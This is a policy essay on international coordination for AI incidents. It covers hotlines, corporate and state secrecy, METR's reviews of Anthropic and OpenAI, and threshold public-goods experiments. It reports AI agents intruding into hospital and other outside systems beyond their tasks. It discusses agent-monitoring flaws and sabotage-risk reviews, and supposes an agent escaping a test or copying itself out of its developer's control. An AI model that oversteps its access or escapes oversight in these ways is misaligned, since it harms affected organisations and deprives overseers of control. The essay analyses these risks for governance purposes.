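Nuclear accidents are easier to detect than AI incidents because radioactive material drifts across borders, where anyone with the right instrument can find it. Even then, the state responsible may not admit to the accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had occurred, and no state ever took responsibility for the release. An AI agent, by contrast, leaves its traces in the records of the developer and the victim. In Australia, the victim's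 records triggered no alarm, so for months nothing forced OpenAI to explain itself.

A government can use wind direction to work out which neighbours to warn about a nuclear release. An AI developer has to search its own records to find out which organisations its agents reached, and that search took OpenAI weeks. A first notice might therefore have to go to many countries before anyone knows which ones the incident affects.

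The health system also shows that a country can suffer for reporting openly. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expected new restrictions on its AI companies after every report would be tempted to classify incidents as minor.

### Accident or attack

The main argument for a hotline between the United States and China is that one side could mistake an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. He called a hotline a step in the right direction.

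A government could plausibly mistake an AI agent for a spy. If a Chinese hospital network found an intruder working from American servers, it would see the intruder get past controls, read internal files and leave files of its own, as a spy would. Only the developer would have the record showing that the intruder was an AI agent trying to answer a question about skin medicine. Officials might also have little time to think. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

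The Australian case gives this argument only limited support. Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI had explained the intrusion before anyone there found it, so nobody had reason to suspect the US government. There is no public case in which the United States or China mistook an AI accident for an attack, so the argument is based on what could happen between rivals.

There are good reasons to doubt that either side would use the channel candidly. Admitting an incident could reveal what an unreleased model can do. The two governments traded accusations about the copying of American models in the same month they agreed to the channel, and The Straits Times reported that some analysts doubted they would use it effectively. Earlier hotlines have a poor record too. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador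 in Beijing for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

A government that had ordered an intrusion could also send a false warning blaming a runaway agent, and the other side would have no quick way to check. The sender could make its claim more believable by stopping the agent, naming every system the agent had entered and handing over part of the agent's task record. A spy agency would hesitate to reveal that much, so the offer would be more convincing than an apology.

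On balance, the hotline is worth having, though for a narrower purpose than the announcements implied. A government has a strong reason to explain an accident if it expects the other side to discover it and assume the worst. It has much less reason to disclose an accident the other side hasn't noticed, and most of what researchers could learn from incidents lies in those cases. The hotline could therefore help prevent a crisis without giving either country a full picture of the other's failures.

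A warning would still have to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. OpenAI's email similarly went unread for a day and a half.

Routine use is the best way to make sure a warning line works when it is needed. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have notified each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia said it would continue when it suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. Staff on both sides handle these notices as ordinary work, so they know the line works and who is on the other end. The United States and China could start with test messages and reports of minor AI incidents that embarrass nobody.

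## What commercial and state secrecy keeps out of the discussion

The sender of a warning decides what to disclose. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, even though doing so revealed little of commercial value. Companies and governments have stronger reasons to conceal how they train a model, how to break a widely used code or what a classified test found. People who discuss AI safety across borders therefore lack much of the relevant evidence and often can't tell how much is missing.

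### Four kinds of withheld information

| Kind | Who holds it | Who needs it for safety | What disclosure could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets about models and training | Frontier developers | Institutes and regulators judging how fast risks are growing | The developer's lead; faster progress by its rivals |
| Findings that could help an attacker | Whoever found the flaw | Owners of affected systems; other developers | Attacks before anyone has repaired the flaw |
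| Classified information | Governments and their cleared contractors | Developers' security staff; foreign institutes | Exposure of intelligence sources and military weaknesses |
| Facts that could create legal or reputational liability | Developers; agencies whose systems failed | Victims; regulators; other developers | Lawsuits, fines and lost customers |

Publishing a flaw that helps attackers is usually dangerous only until the system's owner repairs it. After that, publication does little harm and helps others avoid the same mistake. Developers tend to guard trade secrets for longer, because a trade secret stays valuable until competitors work it out for themselves.

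The law often bars people who need classified information from seeing it. With few exceptions, only American citizens can get a US security clearance, and frontier developers employ many researchers who are not citizens.

Anthropic's incidents show why a company might prefer not to look too hard for embarrassing facts. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August that the search had missed some transcripts. They were collecting material for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

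Anthropic notified everyone affected, but each disclosure gave critics and possible plaintiffs more information to use against it. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, recounts that the company later retreated from that letter and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

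There can be more than one reason to withhold a fact, and the holder chooses which one to give. A bad test result for an unreleased model is both a trade secret and an embarrassment. An outsider who hears only that the result is "commercially sensitive" cannot tell which reason mattered more.

### How partial sharing works

Most of these secrets can be shared in a limited way. The simplest way is a confidentiality agreement, in which the recipient promises not to pass the material on without permission. These agreements often cover testing before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements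 with US AI Safety Institute*. Two governments can pool evidence this way, but a third learns little more than that a test took place. Outsiders may not know the terms of the agreements either. Felstead (2025) noted this problem with the Frontier Model Forum in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

A developer or institute can also publish summary results. Once the model is released, a foreign institute can run its own tests and check whether the results match the summary. The comparison is imperfect because pre-release testers often get a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

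A redacted report gives more detail but leaves out selected passages, so its value depends partly on whether an independent reader has seen the full text. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and reported on the cuts Anthropic had made for the public version (METR, 2026).

METR also acts as a trusted intermediary between companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it non-public information about the AI agents they use internally, which let METR assess all four companies without any of them revealing secrets to the others. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But a company could withdraw without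 METR announcing it, so readers cannot assume that the published assessments cover every company that began the process.

METR is funded by donations, although developers give it free access to their models. It also works with Britain's institute and advises the EU's AI Office. Both benefit from its general expertise, but its promises of confidentiality to developers limit what it can tell either about any one company.

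Embedded evaluators have access closer to an employee's. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently reveal whether it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

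The table shows what a foreign government or a rival company can verify under each arrangement.

| Method | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The material it receives, if it signs | That the other side held nothing important back |
| Testing before release | The model's behaviour, if it runs the tests | How the company trained the model; that the released version is the same |
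| Summary results | Whether the public model behaves as described | The test conditions and the failures left out |
| Redacted report | Whether the remaining argument makes sense | The evidence behind the missing passages |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary's funding, methods and past accuracy | Its reading of evidence that nobody else can see |
| Embedded evaluator | The terms of access, if the parties publish them | The full findings; whether the company fixed the problems |

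A rival company usually has less access than a government does. A developer is unlikely to let a competitor test its unreleased model, and competition law gives both companies another reason for caution.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The public copy of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits passages that METR could read. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's researchers examined the claim in October, using only the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

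The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public copy could have reached the same verdict and still relied too heavily on the monitoring. That mistake would matter more with each new model, because growing capabilities will eventually remove the main reason for the verdict.

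Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company read the draft. This is to Anthropic's credit, but when a company has these rights, readers cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews.

METR had far better access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks, it interviewed staff and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

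In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts, who cannot see it, might have read it differently.

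Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second concern is a serious one for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, because a published method that doubles the speed of research would probably spread within weeks.

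The argument for secrecy does not cover everything withheld from the public. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but ruled out a doubling so far. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The numbers barely differ, but the public wording sounded much more certain. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure would not help a competitor build anything. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons to word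 such statements carefully.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic has published some dangerous-sounding research in full. In July 2026 it described two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, so publishing them helped other cryptographers without endangering anyone.

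On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption that protects the internet. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They disclosed that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and that both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*).

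The joint statement's advice to replace the older encryption soon is useful to a foreign government, but the statement is much less help in deciding how soon. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, while the NSA had warned that week of a "significant threat". Both assessments could be true whether the attack needs years of further work or a well-funded spy agency could soon carry it out.

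Anthropic and OpenAI said they had "promptly reported" the cryptographic weaknesses they found to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether the reports were prompt without knowing when the companies found the weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to have continued, arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway.

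Foreign governments have particular reason to be uneasy about the NSA's role, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. For about five years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company. After its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017, the WannaCry attack used it against computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. There is no public sign that the NSA is exploiting the new findings, but allies and rivals would have trouble ruling it out.

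The companies could prove that some attacks work without explaining them. A foreign agency could create a new key, keep the secret half and ask the company to work it out. A correct answer would show that the attack works at that strength and would reveal little about the method. This test suits an attack that runs in hours, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a smaller speed-up, like the one against AES, is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement, and would normally need to see the attack to do so.

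### The American testing framework

The US government has been more secretive about its tests of AI models than about the encryption flaws. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out President Trump's testing order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By early August, they had finished the voluntary framework for examining models before release. They briefed a few invited companies and told them the public would not see the framework.

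CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". A foreign buyer or regulator therefore knows that a review took place but not which standard the model had to meet or whether reviewers asked for changes.

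The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework's terms, its list of participants and the rules on early access. The White House argued that national security tests can contain classified information. Its spokesperson also said that officials would not necessarily share unclassified material with the public, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is an odd defence for a safety framework, since it implies that officials could withhold parts of it without a security reason.

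In September the US government released 132 pages that revealed its secret AI evaluation framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). At the end of October the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the office withheld all 30 records it held on the subject, citing national security.

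Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued for narrow restrictions rather than blanket secrecy. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, but publishing the definition of a covered model and the general criteria for judging one would help an attacker very little. The article also noted that outsiders may suspect favouritism whichever way a review goes.

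The secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a concern in the industry that companies not briefed by officials may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. Foreign developers have even less information about it.

### Distillation and the talks with China

Secrecy and suspicion reinforce each other in the dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's output. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation and said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". The Straits Times reported that China called the accusation "groundless".

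Outsiders have trouble judging whether Chinese firms deliberately trained their models on the output of American ones, because the American companies hold the records of the accounts that queried their models and the Chinese firms hold their training data. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence, since the internet is full of text by American chatbots and any developer may collect it by accident. A neutral expert could compare the account records with the training data, but each side would have to open files it treats as trade secrets.

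Distillation is a safety issue as well as a commercial one, because a copy can acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Amodei has said that distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic and that he worries more about national security and safety. He said this while defending the company's record against a critic, so he had reason to stress principle over profit. Anthropic still has an obvious interest in stopping rivals from getting its research cheaply.

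The dispute makes shared testing harder because evaluating a model looks much like copying it. In both cases, somebody sends thousands of chosen questions and records the answers. If a Chinese institute asked for unusual access to an American model, the developer would have to trust that the institute only wanted to measure risk. Anthropic already refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. Developers also hide information that safety researchers could use. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it withheld the model's full written reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

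The accusations have not stopped official talks on an alert system. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thought the two governments could take up distillation in later meetings, once they trusted each other more. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that an alert system needs only shared weaknesses, and that trust can come afterwards. That seems right for emergency warnings, but joint tests of unreleased models need far more trust, and the distillation dispute has probably ruled them out for now.

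### Safety research that rivals can share

Cooperation on some safety research carries much less risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in an area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying what another party is doing with AI may be suitable areas for cooperation.

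A verification tool might measure how much of a data centre's computing power goes into training without revealing anything about the model. Rivals have good reason to develop such a tool together, because neither would trust one that the other designed alone. The main danger is that a partner could plant a hidden flaw. Publishing the full design and letting each country build its own copies would reduce that danger but not remove it.

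Protocols set out what people should do, such as which records to keep after an incident or who must approve a risky test, and reveal little about how to build a model. The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing safety measures with a rival. In December 1962 the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton publicly described American work on electronic locks for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The locks made accidental or unauthorised use less likely without making the weapons more powerful, so the United States was safer if its rival had them too.

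Two countries can safely compare how they grade answers and report uncertainty, but tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A set of questions about making a pathogen, for example, may show which steps matter most. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are also harder to share, because they make the model more useful to its owner.

Alignment methods are harder still to classify. Felstead includes them among the things American developers could exchange, because good safety techniques would then spread faster. But a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide a model's training, began partly as a safety technique and later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. An American company might exchange such methods with a domestic competitor but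 not with a Chinese one. Guest and colleagues warned that fear of leaks could lead institutions to keep their staff away from international dialogues, so organisers need to agree which subjects are open for discussion before they send invitations.

### Testing the case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify when a reader could do harm with the withheld information, such as an attack on encryption, a classified test question or a method for speeding up AI research. It is much harder to justify for conclusions and basic facts about the process, such as the definition of a covered model or Anthropic's own doubts about a figure, because disclosing them endangers nobody.

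Critics who think secrecy mainly shields companies from scrutiny can point to those doubts and to the monitoring examples that only METR saw. But the same cases are partly evidence against that view, because Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators in, and Anthropic let METR publish unfavourable conclusions that it could have blocked. The evidence suggests that companies accept scrutiny until it hurts their business, and decide for themselves when to limit it.

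METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, and has proposed letting them share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Anthropic's fourth incident suggests that outside access can instead help developers discover problems, since the company noticed the missing transcripts while preparing to show its records to METR. This is only one case, but it favours giving a few independent people deep access over making companies publish more.

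Outside reviewers need to be able to tell readers when a company has cut something important. In the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It had no such right in the OpenAI pilot, though it expected more openness in future pilots. Granting this right does a developer almost no harm, because readers learn only that something was withheld. A foreign regulator that cannot see the evidence could reasonably refuse to rely on any review conducted without this right.

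## Why parties that favour coordination still hold back

Companies and governments do little together to prepare for an AI failure, even though much of that work is lawful and reveals no secrets. In public they sound more enthusiastic. When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had fully endorsed the plan, and that Musk's AI company had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work. Some of these statements may be insincere, but a company that means what it says can still have good reason to wait for others to act.

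### Free-riding, assurance and precommitment

Shared preparations, such as emergency staff, a common format for warnings, joint exercises and agreed plans for shutting systems down, help every developer and government, including those that contribute nothing. The burden falls on whoever pays for the staff, delays a model or reveals its plans. Anthropic, for example, bore the expense and embarrassment of searching its transcripts for incidents, and its competitors could read the results for free.

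Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a group member is tempted to free-ride when its benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, it would lose more by contributing than it would gain, and its choice has little effect on theirs. If every member reasons this way, nobody produces the benefit.

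In an assurance problem, a party would contribute if enough others did, but fears contributing to an effort that fails. The usual remedy is to change what the parties expect one another to do. Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, instead proposed making it less risky to contribute, through guarantees like bank deposit insurance. An insured depositor has little reason to withdraw money just because others might.

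Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to a certain action if a specified event occurs, so that others can rely on it. Anthropic tried this in 2023, when it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It substantially changed the policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company mainly justified the change by citing a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

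A company's promise is easier to keep if it depends on what competitors do, but it reassures them less, because each company may be waiting for another to move first. Still, companies sometimes accept a limited disadvantage alone, as Anthropic did when Amodei announced its six-week training delay in November.

### Five developers and one response system

In an invented example, five developers can each pay 2 towards an emergency response system worth 6 to each of them. The system works only if at least four pay, and it then protects all five. Each developer gains 4 if everyone pays and nothing if nobody does.

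One developer's payment makes a difference only if exactly three of the other four pay. If fewer pay, it loses its money, and if all four pay, the system works without it. Game theorists call a payment that decides the outcome "pivotal". Paying always costs the developer 2 but brings it an extra 6 only when the payment is pivotal, so paying is worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal exceeds one third. McBride (2010) sets out this rule in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*.

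If each of the other four parties contributes with independent probability p, the chance that exactly three contribute is 4p³(1-p). The factor of 4 is there because any of the four could be the one that doesn't.

| Chance that each other developer pays | Chance of being pivotal | Is paying worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | No, because too few others are likely to pay |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | Yes |
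| 0.95 | 0.17 | No, because the system will probably work anyway |

Paying is worthwhile only if p is between about 0.59 and 0.88. A developer may therefore refuse because it distrusts the others or because it is confident they will pay, and an outsider sees the same refusal either way. Reassurance that raised a distrustful developer's estimate of p from 0.50 to 0.75 would lead it to pay, but if the developer became convinced that all the others would pay, it would keep its money.

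Now suppose nobody knows whether the system needs three, four or five contributors, and each number is equally likely. At p = 0.75, the chances of being pivotal in the three cases are about 0.21, 0.42 and 0.32. The average is about 0.32, so contributing is no longer worthwhile. Greater trust cannot change this, because the chances that exactly two, three or four others contribute add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed one third.

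Uncertainty about how many developers must pay can occasionally help, though. If the system were worth 10 to each developer, paying would be worthwhile with only a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. At p = 0.95, a developer that knew four contributors were enough would keep its money, but one that thought five might be necessary would pay.

McBride tested this idea on students in groups of five. Wider uncertainty tended to lower contributions when the shared benefit was small and raise them slightly when it was large, but the pattern was weak. Only about 65 per cent of decisions followed the one-third type of rule. Students were still more likely to contribute when they thought their contribution might decide the outcome, so the rule is a better guide to why people hold back than to what any individual will do.

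### Refunds and compulsory shares

An outcome in which exactly four developers pay is stable, because none of the four wants to drop out and the fifth has no reason to join. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that games of this kind always have such an outcome. However, every developer would prefer to be the one that does not pay.

Two rules could change their reasoning. A refund returns the money if fewer than four pay. A compulsory share makes the fifth developer pay once the other four have. The table shows how much a developer can expect to gain or lose by paying voluntarily, assuming four contributors are needed.

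| Rule | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | -0.50 | +0.53 | -0.97 |
| Refund | +0.88 | +1.05 | -0.94 |
| Compulsory share | -0.38 | +1.16 | +0.66 |
| Both | +1.00 | +1.69 | +0.69 |

The refund persuades a developer that distrusts the others, and the compulsory share persuades one that expects them to contribute anyway. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested each rule separately in three experiments. The refund did no better than no rule, while the compulsory share raised contributions significantly. They suggested that a refund can undermine itself because people who expect it to persuade others have more reason to keep their own money. The players' stated expectations partly supported this explanation.

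Refunds also work better for money than for other contributions to AI safety, because a company cannot recover the months it lost by delaying a model or the secrecy of a plan that a competitor has read. A promise that takes effect only once enough others have signed gives protection similar to a refund, although competition law limits what rivals may promise each other about release dates. Compulsory shares need an authority that can collect them, and neither the Paris Call nor the White House accord has one.

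### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Economists and psychologists have studied this problem mostly with climate change in mind. In a typical experiment, players contribute to a common fund and all risk losing the rest of their money if the total falls short of a threshold. The original game gave six players €40 each and asked the group to collect €120 over ten rounds. Only about half the groups succeeded even when failure carried a 90 per cent chance of that loss, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

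Later games let players communicate. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned everyone in the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, but neither was binding.

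When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten did so when the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group bought enough to be safe. On average, these groups set higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold (166 chips against 152) but bought about half as many chips (77 against 151).

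Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with 500 students to find out how much uncertainty about the threshold prevents collective action. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of W chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/W. Buying it is worthwhile only if 15/W is more than 0.95, so the range must be narrower than about 16 chips.

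| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down close to where the theory predicted. In the 145 to 155 game, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

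Late information can still help if it is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Australia play for ten rounds in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of groups collected that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent did. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised the share to just 40 per cent, while a warning that narrowed the range to $108–$132 raised the share to 70 per cent. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be chance, but contributions after the narrower warning were clearly higher.

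A larger experiment suggests that the cost matters as much as the uncertainty. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested 750 people online in groups of five. When a known target required half their money, every group reached it. When the target required three-quarters, 64 per cent of groups reached it if they knew exactly where it was, and 28 per cent if they did not. Other groups aimed at the lower target and then learned halfway through that the real one was much higher. They gave more afterwards, but even with the most precise warning, only 36 per cent of these groups reached the higher target.

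### How far the results apply to AI

The game's figures do not transfer to AI development. Most players had the same resources, everyone shared the loss, and only small sums were at stake. Frontier developers differ in size and position, so the same pause could help one and ruin another. A company might also escape much of the harm from a disaster it helped to cause, which would give it less reason to contribute than the players had. Players could see what others had given, but a developer can rarely check how much a rival spends on safety. Hurlstone and colleagues themselves warned against applying their figures directly to climate negotiations.

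Companies and states do have some advantages over the players. They deal with each other for years, and governments can pass laws, sign treaties and punish anyone who breaks them.

Voluntary pledges become unreliable when nobody knows how much is enough, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. AI may be an especially hard case. Climate scientists can at least suggest a range for a dangerous threshold, but nobody can give a well-supported range for the capability at which AI becomes catastrophic or the amount of preparation that would prevent a catastrophe. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they did not even know the probabilities of different thresholds. They did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

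Governments can also change the incentives without finding the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg pointed to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and to technical standards for oil tankers, which became more valuable to each country as others adopted them. President Macron's suggestion that companies accept the Paris principles to gain market access resembles the trade restrictions. A common format for incident reports could work more like the tanker standards, since it becomes more useful as more parties adopt it.

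### What company safety policies leave out

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers plan mainly to prevent disasters and give too little thought to responding together when prevention fails. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify who decides and which capability levels trigger extra safeguards, but each framework governs only its own company's conduct. A cloud provider, a regulator or a rival developer can't tell from them what to expect once a model reaches one of those levels.

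The policies also sort risks by type, so a mixed case may not fit any one type. Mengesha's examples include a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biological laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. People might disagree about whether the second case is an emergency.

Mengesha accepts that prevention deserves most of the effort, but argues that even 99 per cent reliable prevention would sometimes fail. Companies underinvest in joint response because speed brings them customers, while the benefits of resilience go to everyone. They also have to pay to keep their warning indicators up to date, and false alarms damage their credibility. Other fields have dealt with these problems partly by assigning roles before an emergency, as nuclear and health authorities have done for notification.

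The argument relies on published policies, so it may miss private arrangements such as those between members of the Frontier Model Forum. But the Medicare intrusion supports the argument, because OpenAI and the Australian government had to work out afterwards whom to contact. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the parties need to share evaluation evidence, records of commitments and incident information.

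Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012 that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold made no significant difference to cooperation. Mengesha overstates this part of the experimental evidence, writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 finding is useful for AI policy because experts disagree widely about how bad a failure could be. Developers who disagree about this might still cooperate if they could agree on which events should trigger a response.

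### How the Scenario Response Registry would work

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their emergency plans with a public authority. The table shows how a hypothetical case would move through the registry.

| Step | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of possible emergencies | An AI agent escapes a test and enters hospital networks in three countries |
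| Filed plans | Each party states what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would use | The developer will stop the agent once a hospital confirms the intrusion; the health agency will alert hospitals once the developer reports it |
| Comparison | The authority looks for gaps, conflicts and duplicated work | The developer and the health agency are each waiting for the other |
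| Drills | The parties rehearse the scenario | The cloud company's night staff have no authority to cut off a customer |
| Revision | The parties change their plans, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents | The developer will act on its own evidence; the night staff get the authority |

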